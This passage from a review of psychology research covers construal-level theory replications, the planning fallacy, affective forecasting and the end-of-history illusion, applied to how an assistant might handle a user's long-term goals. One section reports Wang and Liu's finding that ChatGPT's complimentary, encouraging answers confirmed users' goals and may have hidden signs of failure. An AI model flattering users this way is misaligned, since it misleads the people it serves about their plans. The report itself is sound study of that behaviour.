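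Combining experiments does not help if researchers mostly publish the ones that worked. Calderon and colleagues calculated that the typical earlier experiment on abstraction, with about 70 participants, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.68 or larger. If the true effect of time is 0.08, such an experiment would detect it about 5% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 5,000 people. It is therefore hard to explain why nearly all the small experiments in a literature would succeed, unless the true effects were large or many failures went unreported.

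Maier and colleagues argued for the second explanation in 2024. They reanalysed Soderberg and colleagues' data using a method that estimates how much selective publication has inflated the results. Their corrected estimate for the effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero, and they found far more positive results in the literature than experiments of that size should produce.

Even some sceptics of the theory criticise the method Maier and colleagues used. The Replication Index blog post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) predicted, well before the multilab results, that the project would find an effect below 0.2. But a later post on the same blog, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, warns that the method can pull real effects towards zero, so an estimate near zero is not by itself evidence that there is no effect. The multilab project does not depend on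 such corrections, because it collected new data and reported all four results whatever they were.

### Objections to the multilab test

A commentary in the same journal, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defends the theory and attributes the failure to how the project was run. It argues that many participants were inattentive, that some were not native speakers of the language they were tested in, and that some translations lost the original meaning. It also argues that some manipulations of distance were weak or confusing, and that the checks on them did not test the manipulations participants had experienced. It reports a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of distance in time.

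Inattention does seem to have been common. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of people afterwards incorrectly reported when they had imagined the activities taking place. Excluding them left the effect at 0.08, although the confidence interval then just included zero. The results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that language or country mattered. A few bad translations therefore can't explain the result, though a weakness shared by all the versions could.

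The complaint about the checks has some basis, because no participants rated the distances they had worked with. To avoid influencing their answers, the researchers had them rate the distances from one of the other experiments instead. These raters felt that "next year" was much further away than "tomorrow" (d = 0.98), so it is hard to call the difference weak. Laboratories where the distances felt more different did not find larger effects.

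Both sides find an effect of time in the predicted direction, so they disagree less than the word "failed" suggests. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood report an earlier, large experiment with an analysis fixed in advance. They also found an effect in that direction, but it was much smaller than the original. Distance in time probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, but an effect of 0.08 is too small for an assistant to notice in any one user. A better questionnaire might show a larger effect. The one Calderon and colleagues used covers only the contrast between why and how, which is one part of what the theory means by abstraction, and they mention a revised version that may be more sensitive.

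### Whether people still give feasibility too little weight

Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out desirability and feasibility, the part of the theory that matters most for declared goals. They wanted direct measures of abstraction, and ratings of desirability and feasibility measure its supposed effects. The project therefore did not test whether students choose harder assignments for later, or whether people forget the cost of a distant goal.

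People might still neglect feasibility when they state distant goals, even if the theory is wrong about why. They might expect to be less busy later or hope somebody will help, and neither reason has much to do with abstract thought. But a shift in abstraction as small as 0.08 could hardly produce a large change in what people choose. Calderon and colleagues make this point about downstream consequences in general and call for other explanations. Either something else makes people neglect feasibility, or they neglect it less than the original experiments suggested.

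Direct replications would help to decide between these, but few exist. Blessmann, Helfers and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future*, set out to repeat the study of course assignments and test whether interest counts for more in distant choices. However, FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only one replication of the 1998 paper, the multilab test of abstraction, in its entry *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*.

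The indirect evidence is discouraging. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference on improving psychological research, described replications of 20 published studies chosen at random from the literature on the theory. The replications used samples two and a half times the original size, with 6,513 people in all. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation of less than 0.10, or a d of about 0.2. Much of this literature concerns judgements and choices, so the results probably apply to those as well as to abstraction.

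The theory predicts that people apply their moral principles more strictly to distant acts and pay less attention to the circumstances, which is similar to caring about a goal and overlooking its practical difficulties. In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, 116 Serbian students judged morally offensive acts with mitigating details, set either the next day or the next year. The timing made no difference, even when the researchers added data from the original Israeli study and an American replication, for a total of 210 people. A second experiment, on whether people judge others more harshly than themselves, did support the original finding.

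The studies of assignments and planned hours may hold up, but they are small experiments in a field where similar results often haven't. They also covered delays of nine weeks to a year, while the novelist is thinking about the rest of her thirties. An assistant should not discount what she says about the novel merely because forty is a long way off.

### Misjudging how long things take

Research on the *planning fallacy* supports the case for neglected costs without relying on construal-level theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term for the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar projects have overrun before. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students who were finishing honours theses to predict when they would hand them in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only about 30% finished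 by the date they had predicted. They had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met them.

Predictions of when a thesis will be finished can be checked against the actual completion date, but a stated goal usually can't be checked this way. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they made predictions, most described how the work would go and few mentioned how long earlier work had taken. In another of their experiments, the optimism disappeared when people had to connect their past experience to the current task. People also did not underestimate in the same way when they predicted how long someone else would take.

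Later researchers have repeatedly found that people underestimate how long large projects take, although they often overestimate very short tasks. If the novelist expects to need two years and underestimates by the same proportion as the thesis students, she will need about three years and three months. Nobody has shown that the proportion is the same for novels, and thesis students have a deadline and a supervisor to keep them on schedule.

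Trope and Liberman distinguish between getting a cost wrong and giving it too little weight. Someone who believes a novel takes two years may change her mind when she hears that it usually takes four, but the figure won't move someone who already knows it and barely considers it when she pictures the finished book. They suggest that people seem to learn so little from earlier overruns because they give the cost too little weight. Buehler's experiment favours the explanation that people get the cost wrong, at least for predictions, since people corrected their estimates when they used what they already knew. An assistant can help correct this kind of error fairly easily, for example by looking up how long the user's last three long projects took.

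### Expecting to be less busy later

Even a correct estimate of the hours can mislead the novelist if she is wrong about how many she will have to spare. Gal Zauberman and John Lynch called the time or money a person expects to have left after her other commitments *slack*. In seven experiments published in 2005, they found that people generally expect to have more spare time in the future than they have now. People usually expect a smaller increase in spare money. This makes it easy to agree in March to do something in November, then regret it when November turns out to be just as busy.

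Expected slack could explain the 81.5 hours that students planned for a week one year away as well as construal-level theory does. If students imagined an emptier week, they would plan more activities and see less conflict between them. Expected slack could also explain the choice of assignments. A difficult English text is easier to fit into a week with nothing else to do, so a student who expects such a week can reasonably choose the interesting topic.

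Expecting more spare time in the future can explain why Trope and Liberman's students found hard, interesting assignments more attractive, and easy, dull ones less attractive, when the assignments were further off. Ease is valuable mainly to people who are short of time, so an easy assignment loses much of its appeal in a week that looks empty. Trope and Liberman considered a related explanation, that people are more optimistic about what they can manage in the distant future, but objected that optimism would explain only the greater appeal of the hard assignments.

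Expected slack can mislead an assistant that manages a calendar. When the novelist promises her weekends to the book, they look free because nobody has asked for them yet. Birthdays, illnesses and climbing courses come up later, and if the assistant counts each one as a lapse, it holds her to free time she never had. Her past calendar gives a better estimate. If she has averaged two free weekends a month over the past two years, the assistant can plan for two and tell her what that means for the book.

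### Planning long-term goals with ChatGPT

People now often make such plans with an AI model, which could point out costs they overlook. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) observed 14 people, aged from 20 to over 80, who each chose a personal goal and planned it with ChatGPT in a session of about two hours. Goals included losing weight, preparing to make films, becoming a health influencer and staying curious in old age, but some participants planned only a trip or a birthday party. The researchers interviewed participants about each answer as it came.

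ChatGPT was good at breaking large goals into steps, and several participants found this motivating. One, who was planning how to manage anxiety, said that dividing a big goal into small tasks gave her a sense of control. In terms of construal-level theory, ChatGPT shifted people's attention from purposes to steps, which should make them consider feasibility. But the steps were often suited to an idealised life. A man who wanted a schedule for study and exercise complained that plans had to be realistic about his free time. Another participant would arrive at night, but the plan was written for daytime.

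Wang and Liu argue that the model's encouraging tone made this worse. The model repeatedly confirmed people's goals and described how well things would go, which sometimes hid signs of possible failure and made people overconfident in its plans. One participant said the answers would be more believable "if it didn't compliment people so much".

The claim about overconfidence is Wang and Liu's interpretation of the interviews. They did not ask participants to estimate their chances before and after the conversation, or check later who lost the weight or made the film. The interviews also contain evidence against the claim. Several participants doubted from the start that their plans were feasible, one asked whether an income target was realistic, and others checked the model's answers against medical websites. The model's confirmation may matter more to people without such doubts, and volunteers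 for a study of planning may not be typical of such people.

A detailed plan can also make a goal seem more manageable without reducing what it requires. If the novelist asks for a schedule, the assistant can produce 150 weekly word targets in a few seconds, and each will look achievable. To work out whether she can keep this up for 150 weeks, the assistant needs to know about the rest of her life, which she may not have described. When it later finds the schedule in its memory, it may take the plan as proof that she has considered what she would have to give up, although she may only have skimmed it.

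Wang and Liu recommend that planning tools simulate obstacles, point out where such plans commonly fail and suggest how to respond. An assistant could do some of this when someone first states a goal. It could ask the novelist which weekends she has in mind, what she would give up for them, and whether she would still want the book if it took twice as long. If she says yes after thinking about four years of Saturdays, the assistant has better evidence of what she wants than the stated goal alone, though she is still guessing how the finished book will make her feel. The assistant should keep its questions short, because the participant who liked having her goal divided into small tasks also said that plans with too much detail made her anxious.

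## How well people predict what reaching a goal will feel like

After thinking about four years of Saturdays, the novelist may still want her book because she expects that finishing it will bring her lasting happiness. Psychologists call this kind of expectation an affective forecast. Since the 1990s they have tested such forecasts by asking people how they would feel after a breakup, an exam or an election, and then asking how people felt once it had happened. They have usually found that people overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect their feelings, which is called *impact bias*. The bias is real, but part of it probably comes from how researchers ask their questions, and it seems weaker for good outcomes, which goals usually are, than for bad ones.

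### How people make the forecast

The novelist has to imagine how it will feel to have finished her book. She might picture a box of printed copies arriving at her door, which gives her a small pleasant feeling now, and she bases her forecast largely on that feeling. People who forecast this way are usually right about whether something will feel good or bad. They know that a weekend in Paris will feel better than surgery, and a pay rise better than a dismissal. They are worse at predicting how intense a feeling will be and how long it will last.

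*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) describes six ways the forecast can go wrong. The novelist may imagine the wrong event, such as warm reviews when the book will get none. She may rely on a common false belief, such as that getting rich makes people permanently happy. She may exaggerate how happy she will be because the thought is pleasant or because it motivates her to write. She may also base her forecast on her initial delight and allow too little for *adaptation*, the fading of feelings as people get used to a new situation.

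The fifth error is *focalism*, which means concentrating on one event and forgetting what else will be going on. She pictures the book and little else, but an ordinary Thursday two years later will also include a dentist's appointment and an argument about the washing-up. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022) recounts a well-known example in which David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked people in California and the American Midwest how satisfied they were with their lives. The two groups gave nearly identical answers, yet both expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied on an 11-point scale. Californians did like their weather more, but it mattered less to their lives than people assumed.

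The sixth error applies only to bad outcomes. People who fail at something tend to find reasons why it wasn't their fault, or why they never wanted it. Gilbert and colleagues call these defences the *psychological immune system*, and call the failure to foresee them *immune neglect*. If the novelist never finishes, she may decide that the publishing industry is dying anyway and feel much better than she expected. People don't usually talk themselves into feeling even better about a success, so immune neglect should make them overestimate how bad failure will feel more than how good success will feel.

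Both forecasts influence how much a goal seems to matter:

apparent stakes = forecast feeling if she reaches the goal − forecast feeling if she doesn't

If a person overestimates how miserable failure will make her, the goal will seem more important than it is, even if she is right about how success will feel.

### The tenure study

The best-known test concerns tenure, a permanent academic post that people pursue for years. Assistant professors who are denied it have to leave. Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after each decision. They also asked 67 former assistant professors, whose decisions dated from the previous ten years, how happy they were now. Of these, 47 had got tenure and 20 had not.

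| Outcome and time since the decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure, years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| No tenure, years 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| No tenure, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of 2.48 points in their happiness over the first five years. The actual difference between those who got tenure and those who were refused it was 0.53 points, too small to distinguish from zero. About two thirds of the overestimate came from expecting too much unhappiness after a refusal, and the rest from expecting too much happiness after success. For later years, they expected a difference of 0.68 points, close to the actual difference of 0.59.

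The study is well known, but only seven of its participants had been denied tenure in the previous five years, so the standard error of their average is about 0.75 points. Different people also made the forecasts and reported the outcomes. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the people who most dreaded being denied tenure may have worked hardest to get it, so those who were denied may have been the ones who cared least.

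Two companion studies also found that people predicted their happiness fairly accurately after good events but underestimated it after bad ones. In the first, students without a partner predicted that they would rate their happiness at 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships rated theirs at 5.91 or 5.71, depending on how long they had been together. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted a rating of 3.89 two months after one, while those who had recently been through one rated their happiness at 5.42. In the second, 25 voters predicted how happy they would be after an election for governor and reported their happiness a month after it. Voters on the winning side were about as happy as they had expected, and those on the losing side were happier than they had expected. Across all three studies, the bias was sizeable for bad events (a correlation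 of about 0.4) and close to zero for good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12).

If this holds for life goals, the novelist's forecast of how she will feel after finishing her book may be roughly right, but her belief that she will never forgive herself if she doesn't write it is probably less reliable.

### Whether forecasts and reports answer the same question

In all three studies, the researchers first described an event and asked people how happy they would be "in general" afterwards. Later they asked how happy people were in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people take the first question to be about the event because they have just been asked to imagine it. On this account, people predict how they will feel when thinking about the event, and researchers compare this with how they feel when thinking about other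 things.

One study surveyed 394 students before and after Barack Obama defeated John McCain in 2008, and found that the accuracy of their predictions depended on how the second questionnaire asked about happiness. When it asked about happiness in general, McCain's supporters were far happier than they had predicted (by 1.44 standard deviations) and Obama's were somewhat less happy (by 0.48). When it asked how happy they were about Obama's election, McCain's supporters had predicted correctly and Obama's had slightly underestimated their happiness. Predictions correlated with later feelings at 0.89 for the question about the election and 0.30 for the general one. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because the calculation included both groups, and it was easy to predict that Obama's supporters would be more pleased than McCain's.

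Another group of students answered the general forecasting question about the next election and then explained how they had understood it. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% said they took it to mean how they would feel when the election came to mind.

In a study of exam grades, Levine and colleagues tried to clear up the misunderstanding. Before predicting their general happiness, some students answered one question about how they would feel about their grade and another about whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, those asked only the usual question predicted 4.42 on a nine-point scale and later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those asked the two extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, which reduced the error to 0.63 points.

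Gilbert and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 1998, arguing that people who forget they won't be thinking about the event later are making a real forecasting error, not one caused by the questionnaire. Levine and colleagues reply that people who make this error, known as focalism, have understood the question, whereas their own students had misunderstood it. The two are hard to separate in practice. In a follow-up, the extra questions raised predicted happiness after a bad grade by 1.46 points, but the change in how students said they had understood the question accounted for only about 0.14 of that. However, asking people afterwards to choose between two interpretations is a crude measure and may miss much of the misunderstanding.

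Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. People overestimated their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations on average, and the error was largest when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* that this analysis left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, miscoded some, and averaged over conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. The two teams disagreed most about seven studies that asked people about a particular event immediately after it. Levine and colleagues had found no bias in those studies (−0.01), but Wilson and Gilbert calculated a bias of 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

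Levine, Lench and colleagues stood by their coding in their 2013 rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, and added an experiment on what counts as "immediately". People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, with an average of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the whole article averaged 4.33 straight afterwards, 3.41 after a few questions about how well written it was, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. Even a short distraction can therefore create much of what looks like a forecasting error. The recalculated figures for the seven studies depend on how a few cases are coded, so they can't settle whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel about the event itself.

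Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. Heather Lench, Linda Levine and colleagues later studied predictions about exam grades and the 2016 American election. They found that people predicted how intense their feelings about the event would be more accurately than how often they would have those feelings or what their overall mood would be. The novelist may therefore be right that she will feel proud whenever she thinks about her book, but still overestimate how often she will think about it.

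Results from studies published from 2019 to 2023 remain mixed. People overestimated unpleasant feelings far more often than they underestimated them. They overestimated and underestimated pleasant feelings about equally often, although some of the underestimates were about bad events. In one study of people running a race, a goal they had set themselves, runners expected to feel more nervous and frustrated than they did, and less confident and proud.

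### Forecasts that are too high can still be useful

The errors described so far are average gaps between what people expect to feel and what they do feel. But someone choosing between goals mostly needs to know which would make her happier, and forecasts that are far too high can still rank the goals correctly. Suppose the novelist and her brother face the same four options, and each option would benefit them both equally. The numbers are invented and show the gain in happiness on a scale from 0 to 10.

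| Goal | Actual gain | Her forecast | His forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a novel | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Learn to climb | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Move to the coast | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Get promoted | 3 | 6 | 5 |

She overestimates every gain by 3 points. His forecasts average 4.5, the same as the actual gains, so a researcher who measured only the average error would call him unbiased. But her forecasts rank the goals correctly (a correlation of 1 with the actual gains), while his have a correlation of −0.6. She would choose the novel, which is the best option, and he would move to the coast, which is the third best.

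Her exaggeration does no harm if it applies equally to everything she compares, but it matters when she weighs a goal against a drawback that she judges correctly. Suppose the lost weekends count for minus 7 points on the same scale. She expects the novel to bring 9 points, so it seems worthwhile, but the lost weekends outweigh the 6 points it actually brings.

Mathieu and Gosling made this distinction in a 2012 meta-analysis and argued that whether people seem accurate depends on which measure researchers use. According to Levine and colleagues, Mathieu and Gosling found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and experienced emotion across 16 studies. This correlation is weak. If scores are normally distributed and two people are chosen at random, the one who predicted more happiness will turn out to be happier about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

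An assistant would have to be careful with this figure, because it measures how well forecasts rank different people who face the same kind of event, and the novelist wants to rank her own goals. She might be better at that, since a habit such as always giving high ratings would affect all her answers equally. Most of the studies also concerned small events such as exams and football games, so they provide little evidence about a goal that takes a decade.

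### Forecasts around marriage, job loss and bereavement

The best evidence on events of that size comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households every year since 1984. From 1991 to 2004, participants rated, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017; journal version 2019) uses these ratings to compare what people expected after a major event with how they felt five years later.

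They compared each person with his or her own level more than three years before the event, which removes the effect of being a generally cheerful or gloomy person. They also allowed for age and for the calendar year. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Measure how far the event moved people's forecasts for five years ahead, at the first interview after it happened.
2. Measure how far their actual satisfaction was from its old level five years later.
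3. Subtract the second number from the first. A negative result means that people were too pessimistic.

| Event | Change in satisfaction in the first year | Change they predicted for five years later | Actual change five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Job loss when a plant closed | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
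| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

People did expect to adapt, but not enough. Odermatt and Stutzer express this as the share of the adjustment that people failed to foresee. Widowed people's satisfaction recovered by 1.26 points between the first year and the fifth, and their forecasts missed 0.63 of that:

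share not foreseen = 0.63 / 1.26 ≈ 0.50

The share was about a third for unemployment, 56% for disability and 48% for marriage.

Marriage is the event in the table most like reaching a goal. Newly married people were too optimistic, which fits the impact bias, but only by 0.13 points on an eleven-point scale, and the result is statistically weak. The error shrank to about a third of that size when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people who had given both a forecast and a report five years later. The errors after separation and divorce were no clearer statistically. People who separated had lost 0.60 points but correctly expected to be back at their old level in five years. The large errors all concern misfortunes, as in the tenure study.

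A forecast can also fail because people misjudge what will happen to them. A widower may be too gloomy because he doesn't expect to meet anyone new. Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at people who were still widowed after five years and found practically the same error as before (−0.63), while the error for those who remained disabled was somewhat larger (−0.32). A lucky change of circumstances can't explain these people's recovery, so they had probably underestimated how well they would adapt. Those who stayed unemployed did not adapt at all and, if anything, had been too hopeful.

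The survey avoids the problem Levine and colleagues identified, because its question about the next five years doesn't mention the event. A different weakness is that people always rated their present satisfaction immediately before the forecast and may have started from that number. But if that were the whole explanation, people who had just separated should also have been too pessimistic.

People made these forecasts after the event, which is a more serious limitation for judging goals. A newlywed who overestimates how good her fifth year of marriage will be already knows what the first months are like. The novelist has never published a book, so she has to guess both how it will feel at first and how quickly the feeling will fade. Her error could well be larger than the newlywed's, but the German data can't show by how much.

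Other researchers who used the same panel found that young adults expect to be more satisfied in five years than they turn out to be, while older people gradually become too pessimistic. A similar study examined East Germans after the fall of the Berlin Wall, which many of them had long wanted. Their forecasts were clearly too optimistic at first but became much more accurate within about five years.

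### Money and fame compared with relationships and growth

Goals bring different changes, and people may adapt to some faster than to others. According to a Medical Xpress (2019) news report on the German study, the researchers think people adapt easily to material goods and less easily to social circumstances. Someone who ignores this difference will overrate a bigger house relative to living near friends. However, the German study did not test forecasts about possessions.

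In a study that supports the same idea, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert asked students who were about to be randomly assigned to a dormitory how happy they would be in each one. As Coleman describes it, the students based their forecasts mainly on the buildings, which differed a lot, and less on social life, which differed less. Yet when asked directly, they said social life mattered more. People comparing options seem to focus on whatever varies most, even if they know it isn't what makes them happy. The novelist could make the same mistake when choosing between two publishers if she compared the advances and forgot about the editors.

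In an experiment published in 2010, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend four weeks pursuing either three *extrinsic* goals or three *intrinsic* ones. Extrinsic goals involve things such as money, fame and an attractive image, while intrinsic goals involve things such as personal growth, close relationships and helping the community. Participants who valued money and fame most also expected the most happiness from extrinsic goals. But reaching those goals didn't improve well-being even for them, whereas people who reached intrinsic goals tended to become happier whatever they valued. Because four weeks is too short to become rich or famous, the experiment tested only small steps towards such goals.

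Longer studies support this, although they measured satisfaction without asking what people had expected. Christopher Niemiec and colleagues followed college graduates and found that those who made progress on intrinsic goals had better psychological health. Progress on extrinsic goals showed no such benefit and was linked to more signs of ill-being. Bruce Headey found in the German panel that people who gave priority to family, friends and social or political involvement became more satisfied over time, while giving priority to career and material success seemed to harm satisfaction. Neither study assigned goals at random, so some of the pattern may arise because people who are already unhappy turn to money and status.

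### Which goals people are most likely to misjudge

People are most likely to overestimate how good reaching a goal will feel when it brings a single change that then stays the same, such as a title, a house or a published book. These changes are easy to picture and get attention when they happen, but people later stop noticing them. Money and fame seem particularly risky goals because some of the people who want them most also expect too much from them.

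Even a large improvement in health can disappoint. Kidney patients in one study that Coleman cites expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, and a year later rated the improvement at 15. The operation was still well worth having, and an assistant that concluded from the impact bias that patients shouldn't want it would make a far worse mistake than the patients did. After the transplant, patients also remembered their earlier quality of life as lower than they had rated it at the time. This made the gain look bigger, so people may learn less from such disappointments than one would hope.

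People can also overrate a goal they hold mainly to avoid a bad outcome, because they overestimate how bad failing would feel. Someone who says she must become a partner at her law firm may expect only moderate happiness from succeeding but years of shame from failing. Evidence on tenure, breakups and bereavement suggests that the shame would fade sooner than she expects. The goal would then seem more important to her than it is, even though she is realistic about the job.

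For some goals, people probably make the opposite error and underestimate how much better they will feel. People adapt poorly to conditions that keep drawing their attention, such as depression and chronic pain, but they don't expect this. In one study that Coleman describes, people thought it would be easier to get used to depression than to paraplegia, when the reverse is closer to the truth. A user who ranks "do something about my back" last, below a kitchen renovation, may be underestimating how much relief would improve her daily life.

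These are averages, and a user's state of mind can matter as much as the kind of goal. Rizeq (2024) reviewed 24 studies in *Affective forecasting and psychopathology* and found that the severity of people's mental health problems was mostly related to how intense their forecasts were, with notable exceptions. Someone who expects little pleasure from anything may state few goals or modest ones. An assistant that lowered her forecasts further to correct for the impact bias would make things worse.

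The goal of writing a novel belongs to more than one of these groups. A novelist who mainly wants to have published a book probably overestimates how good that will feel and how long the feeling will last. If she wants to spend her weekends writing, which she already does, she can check her prediction against how she felt last Saturday.

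## How much people change and how much they expect to change

The novelist can use how she felt last Saturday to predict how writing will feel at forty only if she still enjoys the same things then. By that age she may have had children, moved abroad or become a serious climber. In 2013, three psychologists reported that adults of all ages expect to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older say they have changed over the past ten. They called this the *end-of-history illusion*. Critics have since found serious weaknesses in the evidence, and it remains unclear how far people underestimate changes in their own goals. Researchers know more about how much goals actually change, because they have asked the same people the same questions again after about twenty years.

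### The original studies

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a popular television show. In the largest study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier ("reporters") or as they expected to in ten years' time ("predictors"). Each person's change score was the gap between the two sets of answers, ignoring its direction.

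The study compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions of how much they would change over the next decade with 40-year-olds' reports of how much they had changed over the past decade, so that both groups were describing the years between 30 and 40. People predicted less change than the older group remembered, and the difference was about the same at every age.

Among 2,717 people who rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security, those predicting their future also expected less change than those looking back remembered. The same was true of another 7,130 people, who named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, as well as their best friend, and said whether each had changed or would change. For both values and preferences, the gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over 50.

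A smaller study of 170 people measured the illusion in money. Some participants named their favourite band and said what they would pay today for a ticket to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said what they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average and the second $80. Quoidbach and his co-authors concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now. If they are right, a woman who gives up her Saturdays to work on a book she will finish at forty may also be giving up too much for something she will value less by then.

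"The End of History Illusion" suggests two reasons why people underestimate how much they will change, but tests neither. People tend to be pleased with who they have become, so they may not like to think about changing. They may also find it hard to imagine how they would change, and take this as a sign that they won't.

### Whether people remember how much they changed

People's predictions of how much they will change seem wrong when compared with other people's memories of how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that those memories may be inaccurate. Ideally, researchers would ask people to predict how much they will change, then check with the same people ten years later.

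Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to deal with this by using MIDUS, a long-running survey in which 3,808 American adults had completed a personality questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. MIDUS used a different questionnaire from theirs, so they compared correlations between the earlier and later answers, where a higher correlation means less change. The correlation was 0.52 in MIDUS, 0.51 for the reporters and 0.65 for the predictors. These figures appear to show that people remember the amount of change correctly but predict too little.

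But answers given ten years apart contain separate random errors, which lower the correlation even if nobody has changed. If a fifth of the variation in each set of MIDUS answers were random error, correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.52 to 0.65, which is what the predictors expected. Reporters and predictors answered both versions in one sitting, so their mood and how they understood the words probably changed little between versions. We therefore can't conclude from the comparison that the predictors, rather than the reporters, were wrong.

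MIDUS also contains direct evidence that people misremember how satisfied they used to be. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) examined 2,390 people who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three rounds, about nine years apart. In the second round, they rated their present lives 7.98 on average and their lives ten years earlier 7.45, an improvement of 0.53 points. But in the first round they had rated their lives 7.91, so the actual improvement was only 0.07 points.

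People seem no better at remembering what they used to want. In 2006, single people in a Berlin speed-dating study rated how important 58 characteristics were in an ideal partner. Thirteen years later, Driebe, Stern and colleagues asked 204 of them to rate the characteristics again and say how they thought their ideals had changed (*Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, 2023). The correlation between perceived and actual changes was only 0.20 on average. As a group, they thought a partner's money and status had become less important to them, but their ratings had gone up.

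The study of favourites was meant to avoid this problem, since most people can remember who their best friend was. Jarrett points out that Quoidbach and colleagues cited no evidence for this, though it is a reasonable assumption. His objection to the concert study is stronger. People looking back know whether their old favourite band went on to make bad albums and may already have seen it several times, while people looking ahead can hope their current favourite will get even better. The price difference therefore reflects what people know about the bands as well as how much their tastes have changed.

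The 30-year-olds and the 40-year-olds are also different people who grew up at different times, and the older group may have had more eventful thirties than the younger group will. In a follow-up, 613 people both reported how much they had changed and predicted how much they would change, which rules out the possibility that the two groups read the questionnaire differently. But the analysis still compared younger people's predictions with older people's memories.

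### When "no change" is the best guess

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised the more basic objection that people can expect to change a lot without knowing in which direction, in which case their best single guess may be that they will stay as they are. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a blog about psychological statistics, describes this objection as valid.

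Suppose the novelist rates the importance of creative work at 6 out of 10, and thinks that at forty she is equally likely to rate it at 4 or at 8. If a questionnaire asks for one number, she should answer 6. Her predicted change is then zero, although she is certain to change by two points:

change in the best guess = |average of 4 and 8 − 6| = 0

average size of the change = average of |4 − 6| and |8 − 6| = 2

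Quoidbach and colleagues in effect measured the size of the average change predictors expected, in which possible increases and decreases cancel out. For reporters, who already knew which way they had changed, they measured the average size of the change regardless of direction. The first figure can never be larger than the second and is usually smaller, so predictors would seem to expect too little change even if they all judged the odds of each possible change correctly.

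The study of favourites has the same flaw. If each of a person's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years, her best guess for each one is that it will stay the same. She would then predict no changes, although on average two of the five would change.

Quoidbach and colleagues had partly foreseen this. They asked another 1,163 people either how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years or how much they would change over the next ten. This question does not require anyone to name a direction of change, and people still expected less change than others remembered. Jarrett accepts that this helps but thinks it does not entirely solve the problem, because people may answer such a vague question by picturing themselves in ten years, and the most likely picture looks much like the present. This is still the 2013 paper's best evidence for the illusion, although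 it also depends on memory.

People can also be right to expect no change. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 said they were more open and extraverted than they had been ten years earlier, but did not expect either trait to change over the next ten years. On average, openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. A gap between remembered and expected change therefore doesn't prove an illusion, because people may have changed more in the past than they will in the future.

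An assistant that asks the novelist whether she will still want the book at forty has the same difficulty as the researchers, because "yes" may mean that she can't imagine wanting anything else or that she thinks the chance is 60%. The assistant would learn more by asking how likely she thinks it is.

### The dispute over life satisfaction

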